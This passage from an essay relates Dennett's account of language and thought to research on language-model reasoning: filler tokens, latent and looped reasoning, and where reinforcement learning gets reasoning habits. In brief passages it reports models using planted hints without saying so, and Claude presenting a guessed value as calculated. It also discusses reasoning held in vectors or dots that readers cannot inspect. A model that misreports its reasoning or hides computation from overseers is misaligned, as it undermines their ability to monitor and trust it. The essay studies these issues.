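Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also report that the text matters more for harder problems, but their evidence adds little. It comes from 20 school word problems and DialoGPT-large, an old model built for casual conversation. They count a problem as harder if the model initially gives the correct answer a low probability. Calculated from their published figures for the 20 problems, the correlation between that measure and their index is only about 0.13.

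The four conditions for a serial virtual machine can therefore hold for a model on one problem and fail on the next. The same is true of people. A clerk who needs paper to divide 952 by 7 doesn't need it to divide 10 by 2. If her employer makes her show her working for both, she will write out the second only because he requires it, but she still uses the paper to solve the first.

It also affects how to read the experiments with hints. A question may need a long calculation, but a hint lets the model skip it and copy the letter of the suggested answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the chain of thought. The experiments show that models will take a shortcut when the experimenters plant one, and often fail to mention it, but they provide little evidence about what the chain does when no shortcut is available.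 Bogdan and colleagues' competition problems are closer to that case.

### People who explain what they did

People also give false explanations of what they do. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied the split-brain patient who explained an action with an invented wish for a drink. He attributes this explanation to a system he calls the left-hemisphere interpreter. He thinks everyone has one, and that the surgery only makes it easier to detect.

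The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence from people with intact brains in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they chose it for its quality, and when the researchers asked whether the position could have influenced them, nearly all of them denied it. Their explanations are much like the geographical argument a model gives for "no" when it already leans towards that answer.

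Dennett's theory doesn't require people to know why they think what they think, so these studies don't refute it. He expected people to be wrong about how their own minds work, and called consciousness a user-illusion. The woman looking for flints doesn't need to know which part of her brain remembered the river. So a model that misdescribes its own computation is, if anything, more like a person on Dennett's account.

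An ineffective narrator would be a more serious problem. If the woman would have walked to the river anyway, her question did nothing, and there was no reason for the habit of asking such questions to spread. The studies by Gazzaniga and by Nisbett and Wilson don't show that inner speech is ineffective, because their subjects acted first and explained afterwards, as Claude did with 36 + 59. To test whether words affect a later decision, researchers have to interfere with the words. The experiments in the room with one coloured wall did this by making people repeat recorded speech, which is about as close as researchers can get to deleting a person's chain of thought. The words mattered in some conditions and not in others, as with language models.

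A false explanation can also affect later behavior. Wanting a drink wasn't why the patient got up, but having said it was, he may well go and get one. Similarly, a model can read its whole chain of thought before it answers. Claude wrongly presented its value for the cosine, about 0.8, as something it had calculated, but anything it wrote next could still treat that number as a calculated result.

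## Serial reasoning without words

In Dennett's story, the woman looking for flints gets her answer because the rest of her brain understands her question, so her words have to mean something. Researchers can test whether language models also need meaningful words by removing the words in stages. They can replace a model's reasoning with text about a different problem, then with dots, and finally with vectors that nobody can read. If the model still solves problems that it couldn't solve by answering at once, it didn't need meaningful words.

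Each replacement could help by adding depth or only width. Depth, which Dennett's machine needs, allows a longer chain of steps that each depend on the one before, while width allows more work in parallel.

### Reasoning about the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to find a route through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. A model read the positions of the start, the goal and the walls, and had to write a list of moves. For the chain of thought, the researchers used the working of A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

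$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The line "create 3 4 c7 c12" records that the algorithm reached cell (3, 4) in 7 steps and that the goal is at least 12 steps further on. Every line has an exact meaning, so a program can check the whole trace.

The researchers trained three models of about 380 million parameters on the same 500,000 mazes. The first model's training data contained only the mazes and their solutions. The second's also included the A* trace for each maze, and the third's included a trace from a different maze instead.

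| Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Traces from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The third model never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given, yet it did about as well as the second. When the researchers repeated the experiment with training mazes that contained loops, the model with the wrong traces solved 89.1% of such mazes, compared with 56.2% for the model with correct traces.

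A trace about another maze can't hold part of a route through this one. If the third model had learned to write only such traces, they could give it extra width but no extra depth. Writing the answer gives it some depth, because it writes the route one move at a time and can read each move back, but the model without traces does this too and solved only 10%. The traces may also have helped during training, by giving the network much more data about cells, neighbours and distances. Training a fourth model with rows of dots as long as the traces would help separate these explanations.

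Valmeekam and colleagues also found that models trained on correct traces sometimes solved a maze after writing an invalid trace. When they tested one such model on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training, only about half of its correct solutions followed a valid trace. This is weaker evidence against the traces than it sounds, because a single wrong line among hundreds makes a trace invalid, and the model may not need that line to solve the maze.

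The result doesn't carry over well to larger models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model with 8 billion parameters, on A* traces written out in English sentences. Training on the wrong traces raised the model's score on the training type of maze from 1.3% to 98.0%, which they take as evidence that their findings can generalise, but training on solutions alone raised it to 99.7%. On the mazes with long corridors, the model scored 78.2% with solutions alone, 76.6% with the wrong traces and 99.3% with the correct ones. Compared with training on solutions alone, the wrong traces lowered the score on four of the five kinds of maze, and the correct traces raised it on four of the five.

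*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, argues against treating such text as a model's thoughts and against assuming that correct steps produce correct answers. The maze experiments support this view for small models trained from scratch on one task. They show that intermediate tokens can help even when they don't mean what they appear to mean, but not that they usually help in this way.

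### Pauses and dots

A filler token has no relevant content, so it can't mislead a reader the way a trace from the wrong maze could. In the 2022 experiments on chain-of-thought prompting, a row of dots before the answer didn't help. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) suspected that models had never learned to use such tokens. They added a pause token to the vocabulary of a billion-parameter model and inserted it at a random tenth of the positions in the training text. In testing, they put 10 or 50 pause tokens after each question and ignored the model's output until the last one.

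The pauses helped on eight of nine tasks. The score rose by 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a passage, and by up to 8 on common-sense questions. On GSM8K's school word problems, it rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When the researchers introduced pauses only in the final training for each task, the gains were smaller and some scores fell.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, chose a task on which dots ought to help. The task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

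An attention layer compares positions in pairs, which makes triples awkward. With dots, the network can assign one pair to each dot. At one dot, it adds 75 and 22 to get 97, and in the next layer it looks for 13, the number that turns 97 into 00. It does the same for the other pairs at the other dots, all at the same time. Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model on 10 million lists. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, it got 100% right with dots, while a model that answered immediately got 66%, which was close to guessing.

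They then checked whether the network was really using the dots for this computation. Using lists of 14 numbers, they froze most of a trained network and retrained its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. With 60% of the dots, the network was still right 98% of the time. That is about what one would expect, because they had supplied roughly twice as many dots as there were pairs to add.

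The models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Half of the training examples had dots, and the other half had all the pairwise sums written out in a fixed order. When the researchers trained models on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% on the longer lists, no better than without dots. The models could learn to do a calculation without writing out the steps only if those steps could all be done at once. When each step in the written examples instead depended on the result of the last, as it usually does when people work through a problem, the model failed to benefit from the dots in eight of nine training runs.

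### Why dots add width but not depth

Each dot has its own activations at every layer, so adding dots lets the network do more computation in parallel. But each dot is the same token whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that if the number of layers is fixed and the number of dots may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve every problem in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and none outside it. A single pass without dots is already limited to this class. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that with a fixed number of bits for each number, transformers with dots can do exactly what fixed-depth circuits without majority gates can do. They therefore can't tell whether a long string contains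 an odd or even number of 1s.

Width can still help with problems that look serial. In the five-cup puzzle, dots would give a network room to combine the swaps in pairs. They would help much less with Rule 110, which has no known shortcut.

### Recent models gain from dots without training

Around the end of 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that some recent models benefit from filler tokens although nobody had trained them to. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports his finding that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that require looking up three facts in a row rose from 18% to 34% when 300 tokens of counting came before its answer.

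Brauer and colleagues looked for the same effect in two Chinese models with public weights, which let them examine the activations. Neither model had gone through reinforcement learning for chain-of-thought reasoning.

| Example question | DeepSeek V3 without and with filler | Kimi K2 without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| What is the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon? | 21% and 24% | 27% and 36% |
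| What is the last letter of the capital of Haryana? | 61% and 70% | 69% and 75% |
| If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% and 61% | 18% and 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. The filler had to come after the question, which fits the idea that the model uses it to work on the question, since earlier positions can't attend to later ones. Kimi K2.5, a later model that does have training in reasoning, could also write its own filler. When the researchers asked it not to reason in words, it complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its score on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

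The equations are the most interesting case because they require several steps in order. In the table's example, the steps give 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Dots can't add sequential steps, but at first sight they seem to have done so here. To check, the researchers used the logit lens, which takes a vector from the middle of the network and computes which token it would produce if it were the final layer's output. Without filler, the values appeared in order from lower to higher layers at the answer position. With dots, the order was the same, but the values were spread over many positions. When the model wrote its steps out, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

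So the dots seem to have given the model more room to carry out a short chain of steps that already fitted into its 60 or so layers. Brauer and colleagues describe this as ordinary single-pass computation spread across positions. They add that the comparison is visual and covers only one task.

They also tested whether the model used what it stored at the dots. They ran it on two problems with the same arithmetic but different middle values (the 81 in the example) and copied the key-value cache at the dots from one run to the other. This changed the answer in 35% of cases. In the model's ranking of possible answers, the answer to the problem the cache came from rose on average from about 236th to 15th, although it came first only 6% of the time. The values the model computes at the dots therefore affect its answer, even though a reader sees only the dots.

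Some models gain little or nothing from filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 recent models 17 kinds of filler, from Fibonacci numbers to lists of animals. The best gains were about 13 percentage points, but the same filler could help one model and hurt another. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell to nearly 0% after lists of animals or fruits, because it wrote long texts instead of short answers.

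One of their results also shows that a gain from filler need not come from hidden reasoning. In a test on four-digit multiplication, they prevented the filler positions from attending to the question, and Qwen3-235B still benefited from the filler. The model can't have multiplied the numbers at those positions, because they had no access to the question. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention at the answer. Showing that a model reasons over dots therefore requires experiments like the cache transplants, in addition to a rise in accuracy.

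### Feeding the vector back

To add depth without words, a model has to return its intermediate result to the bottom layer in some other form. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to reason in abstract tokens that have no ordinary meaning. Unlike a filler dot, such a token can carry an intermediate result, if the model chooses it according to what it has found so far. The text is then still a serial record of the reasoning, but in a code that readers haven't been taught.

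Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the tokens altogether. Part of their motivation was the finding that the brain's language areas stay largely inactive while people reason. In their method, Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), the model reads the question as usual and then switches to a latent mode. Normally, the program picks a token $x_{t+1}$ and gives the network the vector $e(x_{t+1})$ for that token as its next input. In latent mode, the next input is the vector $h_t$ from the top layer:

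$$\text{next input}=\begin{cases}e(x_{t+1}) & \text{when writing}\\ h_t & \text{in latent mode}\end{cases}$$

After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to writing and gives its answer.

This adds depth in the same way a written chain does, because each vector starts again at the bottom layer. A vector can also hold far more information than a token.

The model has to learn to reason in latent steps from written reasoning. Hao and colleagues first trained it on ordinary chains of thought. Then they replaced the first written step with one or more latent steps and trained the model to write the rest. They next replaced the first two written steps, and so on until none remained. They trained the latent vectors only to help predict the text that followed, not to encode the sentences they replaced. Each latent step needs the result of the one before, so training is slow and loses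 the parallelism that made transformers practical.

### Several branches in one vector

The researchers tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using logic puzzles they created, called ProsQA. In a puzzle of this kind, every wug is a dax and also a fep, and dozens of similar rules link those categories to others. Given that Rex is a wug, the model must decide whether he is a zorp or a blick. The rules connect "wug" to only one of the two, and most chains of rules that start from "wug" don't reach it.

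A model trained to write its reasoning often chose the wrong route early and then invented a rule to reach an answer. Coconut was more accurate and generated far fewer tokens, and it improved as latent steps replaced more of the written ones. On GSM8K, the latent steps helped, but Hao and colleagues don't claim that the latent steps beat written reasoning there.

Their explanation is that the vector in a latent step can represent both "dax" and "fep" at once. The next vector can represent the kinds that follow from either, and the model can drop routes as they fail. Computer scientists call this a breadth-first search. To look for it, the researchers interrupted the latent steps and made the model continue in words, which let them see which kinds it was exploring.

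This evidence is suggestive, but a model that was merely uncertain would also give some probability to both words. To establish that the model was searching, researchers would have to show that it extends each route at the next step and that removing one route from the vector changes the answer accordingly.

Not committing to a token also has a disadvantage. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that commitment makes exact computation possible, but risks an early mistake. To add a column of figures, a model needs to carry forward a definite 6, not a mixture of 6 and 7. When a model is searching among many possible routes, it may be better to keep several open.

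### Do the latent steps do the work?

Later experiments have raised doubts about whether Coconut's vectors contain any reasoning. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tried to steer the model by changing the vectors and examined how the model behaved when its training data offered shortcuts. It concludes that the vectors mostly serve as placeholders and that some of Coconut's gains may come from superficial patterns in the data. For example, if one kind of creature is usually the right answer in training, a model can score well by picking it without following any rules.

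Similar doubts apply to models that reason about pictures. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) examined four designs that produce latent vectors between the question and the answer, supposedly to work with visual details that are hard to put into words. The researchers replaced these vectors with several kinds of uninformative ones. In every design, at least one replacement left accuracy about the same, so the model didn't need the contents of its vectors to perform that well.

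Some of these latent vectors appear to carry very little reasoning, even though researchers built them for that purpose, whereas the cache transplants showed that DeepSeek V3 used plain dots to hold values that affected its answers. The models and tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. But a design that allows more serial depth doesn't ensure that a model will learn to use it, especially if training rewards only the right answer and there is an easier way to get it.

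### Running the layers again

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, repeats some of its layers before it writes each token. In a design that Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, the first few layers turn the text into vectors, a middle group of layers processes these vectors over and over, and the last few layers produce the next token. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converts an ordinary billion-parameter model to this design. During training, the number of repetitions $r$ varies at random from one step to the next, so the middle group learns to work with many different numbers of passes. The total depth is

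$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{first}}+r\,L_{\text{middle}}+L_{\text{last}}$$

A model with 2 first layers, 4 middle layers and 2 last layers stores only 8 layers, but repeating the middle layers 32 times would give it a depth of 132.

Looping adds depth, not just width, and needs neither words nor extra positions. Of these designs, it is the closest to Churchland's recurrent networks. With a fixed number of repetitions, a looped model has the same limits as an ordinary model with more layers. But *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proves that the limit rises if the number of repetitions increases with the input length $n$. With enough dots and about $\log^d n$ repetitions, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^d$, where the circuits' depth may also grow as $\log^d n$. For $d=1$, the transformer can follow the five cups through a list of swaps of any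 length.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance and several universities built looped models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). *Solve the Loop* (2026) credits their models and Geiping's with gains in language modelling and reasoning, and reports that very small looped networks do well on hard puzzles when there is little training data. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes two such puzzle solvers. One refines a draft answer along with its latent vectors, and the other stops when further repetitions no longer change its state.

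*Solve the Loop* cites a report that one recurrent model can take as much computation to train as an ordinary model ten times its size, and says that models that reason in vectors remain fragile. A developer therefore has to decide whether to use the computation for extra silent steps or for a larger network that writes its steps down.

### What outsiders know about deployed models

GPT-6 Astra reportedly repeats some of its layers, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the model can pass a chain of unwritten results from one token to the next.

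Outside researchers can measure whether dots improve the answers of closed models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, but they can't repeat the logit-lens or transplant experiments, because those require access to the activations. They also couldn't tell from a short answer whether a model had fed vectors back to itself as Coconut does.

Baherwani and colleagues expect developers to train models for silent computation, because short outputs are cheaper to serve and competitors can't copy reasoning that never appears in the text. When they tried this with Qwen3-235B, reinforcement learning gave the model strong preferences for certain filler tokens but no benefit that persisted in testing.

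### A serial machine without words

Coconut and looped models show that a network can in principle have serial depth without writing a word. Dennett's claim about language is therefore false if it is meant to cover every serial machine. But Dennett was describing a particular brain, whose specialists had no internal route to one another until speech provided one. Engineers built such a route into looped models from the start.

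It is less clear whether a silent chain of steps can be a virtual machine like a clerk's long division. Of the four conditions for one, storage is the easiest to meet, because a vector can hold a result as well as a written number can. The transplant experiments give some evidence that later steps read what earlier ones stored, but the results are less encouraging for prediction. A clerk who finds a different remainder on her sheet will nearly always continue from it, whereas DeepSeek V3 gave the answer matching the transplanted value only 6% of the time. This may be partly because the researchers replaced only what the model had stored at the dots, so it still had access to the original question.

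It is more plausible that words train the machine but needn't be present when it runs. Coconut learns by replacing written steps with silent ones, much as Vygotsky's child first talks through a task aloud and later does it silently. The comparison is imperfect because the child decides when to stop talking, and because looped models can learn from ordinary text without worked solutions. But what Coconut and looped models can do silently still depends on words that people wrote.

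Dennett also thought that words spread habits of thought through a culture, because a person can hear another's useful question and start asking it herself. Vectors do this badly. Each network develops its own way of using the numbers, so a network ordinarily can't use a vector from another. A model that worked out a good method in vectors would have to put it into words before a person, or most other models, could learn it.

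## Where the reasoning patterns come from

A method expressed in words can pass from one thinker to another, which is how Dennett believed people acquired the habit of talking themselves through problems. Language models get their words from people, but it's less clear where they get habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failing method. They may imitate people who did these things in writing, or they may have developed the habits during reinforcement learning because those habits led to right answers.

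### Imitation, then reward

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, most of it written by people. The result is called a base model. If a web page contains the sentence "That gives a negative length, so I must have made a mistake", pretraining makes the model more likely to predict "mistake" after the words that precede it. This happens because "mistake" is the next word on the page, even if the author was confused.

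In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it wrote itself. In the puzzle Countdown, for example, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one response reads: "30 + 3 = 33. Wait, that's one too high. (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32." A program checks the answer and gives it a reward of 1. If this is one of two correct responses out of 16, and the other 14 get 0, the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero gives each correct response a value $A$ of about 2.65.

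Now suppose that after "33" the model had given "Wait" a probability of 2% and "So", which leads to a wrong answer, 98%. If training could adjust the tokens' scores directly, with a step size of $\eta$, it would change them by

$$\Delta z_{\text{Wait}}=\eta A\,(1-p_{\text{Wait}}),\qquad \Delta z_{\text{So}}=-\eta A\,p_{\text{So}}$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the score of "Wait" rises by 0.26 and the score of "So" falls by 0.26, which raises the probability of "Wait" from 2% to 3.3%. Real training takes much smaller steps. It also changes the network's weights, so the effect carries over to similar points in other problems.

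The update can make "Wait" more likely only because the model already wrote it occasionally. If all 16 responses are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the puzzle.

### What changed in R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked solutions, because the company suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. *DeepSeek-R1* reports large gains for the model on the AIME and a rise from about 55% to 90% on the hardest of five levels in another set of mathematics problems.

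The paper also describes an "aha moment" in an intermediate version of the model, which was solving $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. It squared both sides, rearranged the result, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the original equation. Over training, ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "check" and "wait", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

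DeepSeek presents this as a strategy that the model developed by itself. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. Some of the late increase in "wait" may have come from the model having more room to start again. The prompt also told the model to reason before answering, so it did not have to discover that this was worth doing.

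The growth in length also has a more mundane explanation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that DeepSeek's method divides each response's update by the number of tokens in the response. In the Countdown example, a wrong response has a value of about −0.38, which is −0.0038 per token if it has 100 tokens but only −0.00038 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model without this division or the division by the standard deviation, its wrong answers were much shorter and its scores were about as high.

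Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones, so it can't easily explain why R1-Zero's correct responses on 500 mathematics questions averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the base model.

### The base model's awkward silence

Liu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before any of this reinforcement learning, on the same questions. It already wrote "Aha!" and proposed checking its work. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\*" and then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The first phrase looks like a joke from the web, and the self-correction probably came from similar text.

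The phrases that express doubt also differ between model families. Meta's Llama models often write "think again", while Alibaba's Qwen models more often use phrases such as "check again" and "re-evaluate". Liu and colleagues suspect that these differences come from the pretraining text.

R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model, but this doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues took questions on which it sometimes reflected, collected 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. This comparison may understate the value of reflection, since a model could be more likely to reflect when its reasoning is already going wrong, and reflection may also have helped it find solutions during training.

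Some apparent gains from reinforcement learning come from testing the original model with a prompt that lowers its score. A small Qwen model averaged 24.2% on five mathematics tests with Qwen's usual prompt, but 33.1% with the bare questions. Reinforcement learning raised its average to 42.1%. The gain is about half as large when measured from 33.1% instead of 24.2%.

### Teaching Llama to backtrack

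These observations show that the patterns existed before reinforcement learning, but not that reinforcement learning needed them. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether it did by training two base models of about 3 billion parameters on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning. Both began with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

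The researchers looked for four habits in the models' writing: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. To find out whether this caused the difference, they briefly trained Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

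Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits. In the same way, a child could learn to check her sums from a parent who often gets them wrong. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% with empty chains of thought, including some padded to the same length with placeholder tokens.

When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Which habits it strengthens probably depends on the task, and the same list may not fit every problem. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), for instance, replaced working backwards on its list with going through all the cases.

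Solutions to Countdown puzzles are rather direct help, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried ordinary mathematical web pages. They sorted the pages by whether they contained habits such as checking and backtracking, had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups in the same format, and trained a separate copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from each group. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on pages with the habits matched Qwen, while the other improved little.

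This is close to the controlled experiment on self-talk that psychologists can't do with children. It is good evidence that, for a small model on this puzzle, the habits came from text and made the later learning possible. But checking and backtracking were rare even on the mathematical pages. People usually publish the finished proof and leave out the methods that failed. A child can hear her father mutter "no, that's the wrong way round", but a model's training text contains relatively little of this, so reinforcement learning has to make the model do it often.

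### Can many attempts replace training?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing patterns more common, a base model should find the same solutions if it has enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, by Yue and colleagues, found that trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but their base models caught up and often overtook them with many. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

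$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An invented example with two problems shows how training can improve a model's usual score while reducing what it can eventually solve:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 10% | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows in this way as training goes on. It also finds that base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results.

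A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Someone therefore has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

What counts as an ability also matters. A student who remembers to check her work in one exam out of a hundred is in some sense able to do it, but her teacher would still call it progress if she began doing it every time. A base model that needs 100 attempts also needs someone to identify the correct one. Evidence that a pattern was possible before training therefore doesn't show that training contributed nothing useful.

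### Training past the base model

Other researchers think that longer or better-planned reinforcement learning adds abilities in the stronger sense. Nvidia researchers reported in *ProRL* (2025) that after more than 2,000 steps of training on varied tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some problems that its starting model failed however many attempts it had. But the starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning, so the result does not show what reinforcement learning could add to an ordinary base model.

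The choice of training problems seems to matter. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems so that the researchers knew what their models had already seen. It found real gains only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were at the edge of what the model could do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) argued that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

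The sequence of training stages could matter because a model learns nothing from a group of responses that contains no correct one. If the model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 responses has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one. If practice on easier problems first raises its success rate to 5%, the chance is 56%. Each stage strengthens something the model could already do at the start of that stage, but after several stages it may do things the base model would almost never have done.

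This could make the two sides less opposed than their titles suggest. Short training on a fixed set of problems may mostly select among existing patterns, while longer training can build on the patterns it has selected. It remains unclear how far beyond its original patterns a model can get this way, because very low success rates are hard to measure. A base model that fails 1,000 times might succeed on the next attempt.

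### Reasoning in odd words

If models only imitated human reasoning, their chains of thought should continue to look human. Rewarding correct answers does not in itself favor human-looking chains. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a chain, which DeepSeek attributes to the presence of both languages in the pretraining text. R1's training included a language reward, equal to the share of words in the intended language.

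DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned from R1's reasoning. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores remained about the same, and programming scores fell slightly. If mixing languages had made the model's reasoning much better, discouraging it should have lowered the scores more, although a larger model might have benefited more from mixing.

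In 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published excerpts from its chains of thought in which words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "watchers" appear in strange places. These words could be a shorthand that the model uses in its reasoning. They could also be useless words that happened to appear in successful responses during training, which reinforces every token in such responses. Changing the words and checking whether the answer changes would help distinguish these possibilities.

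Drift can also involve using fewer words. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the ones that failed. This is a little like Vygotsky's child, who gradually stops talking to himself aloud. The words in the model's comments came from people, but reward seems to have made most of them unnecessary.

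### Memes and rewards

Memes pass between minds, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward to select among a single model's outputs. The habits the reward strengthens stay in that model unless someone copies the model or its text. Reinforcement learning therefore resembles a smaller part of Dennett's account, in which each person also discovers some habits alone.

The two processes also favour different things. A tune can spread because it is catchy, even if it doesn't benefit the people who hum it. Reward strengthens a habit only if it appears in correct answers, whether or not anyone finds it appealing or even notices it. Reward can also strengthen useless phrases that appear in those answers.

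On the evidence so far, the culture claim is a fairly good account of where language models' reasoning habits begin, but a weaker account of why those habits persist and what form they take. Pretraining supplies rare examples of people checking and correcting themselves. Reward then makes some of these patterns dominant and changes others until they look less human.

Susan Blackmore, a psychologist who developed Dawkins's idea of memes, also links imitation to consciousness, which is closer to Dennett's claim. In *Consciousness in meme machines* (2003), she argues that only a machine capable of imitation would develop a human-like illusion of consciousness. By an illusion she means something that exists but isn't what it seems, in this case a lasting self that has a stream of experiences.

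Susan Blackmore argues that memes compete to be repeated, and that "I believe x" is more likely to be repeated than plain "x". Ideas tied to the word "I" therefore spread, and together they create the impression of an inner owner. The same thing could happen in a machine only if it could imitate and lived among others that shared memes with it. She expected machines that imitated people to become as deluded about having an inner owner as we are.

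Blackmore disputes Dennett's claim that human consciousness is itself a complex of memes. She thinks memes may only distort consciousness, because people who meditate report that the sense of self can disappear while experience continues. She admits that such reports are hard to assess. Dennett considered the illusion of self benign, but she blames it for much greed, fear and disappointment.

Pretraining is large-scale imitation, so base models meet Blackmore's first requirement. It is less clear that they meet the second, because a model in pretraining is trained on what a community of people wrote but passes nothing back to them. It could learn to write "I believe" from sentences in which people had already attached their ideas to a self, without any competition among memes inside it. Its use of "I" therefore can't show whether it has the illusion, and Blackmore says there is no test for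 consciousness in a machine. R1-Zero doesn't test her claim about imitation either, because it was already a skilled imitator before its first reward.

### Models that learn from other models

The origin of R1's "I" is unusually well documented. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person. DeepSeek thought users would find a first-person thinker more engaging, so it had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style. Another model then rewrote more examples the same way, and people checked them. After training on these examples, R1 used "I" more often. DeepSeek warns that the style might lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect DeepSeek's engineering rather than human-like intelligence.

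DeepSeek then used R1's training process to produce about 600,000 samples of reasoning, keeping only those with correct answers and leaving out chains with mixed languages or long paragraphs. It added about 200,000 other samples and trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on all of them. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. A way of writing with "I" spread because people liked it, as Blackmore's theory would predict, but that doesn't show that any of the six models has an illusion of being someone.

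Distillation is closer to Dennett's memes than reinforcement learning is, because it passes patterns from one system to another as text. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* finds that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns, while the reinforcement learning in the study mostly did not. The student doesn't have to find a successful method by chance, because the teacher's text already contains it.

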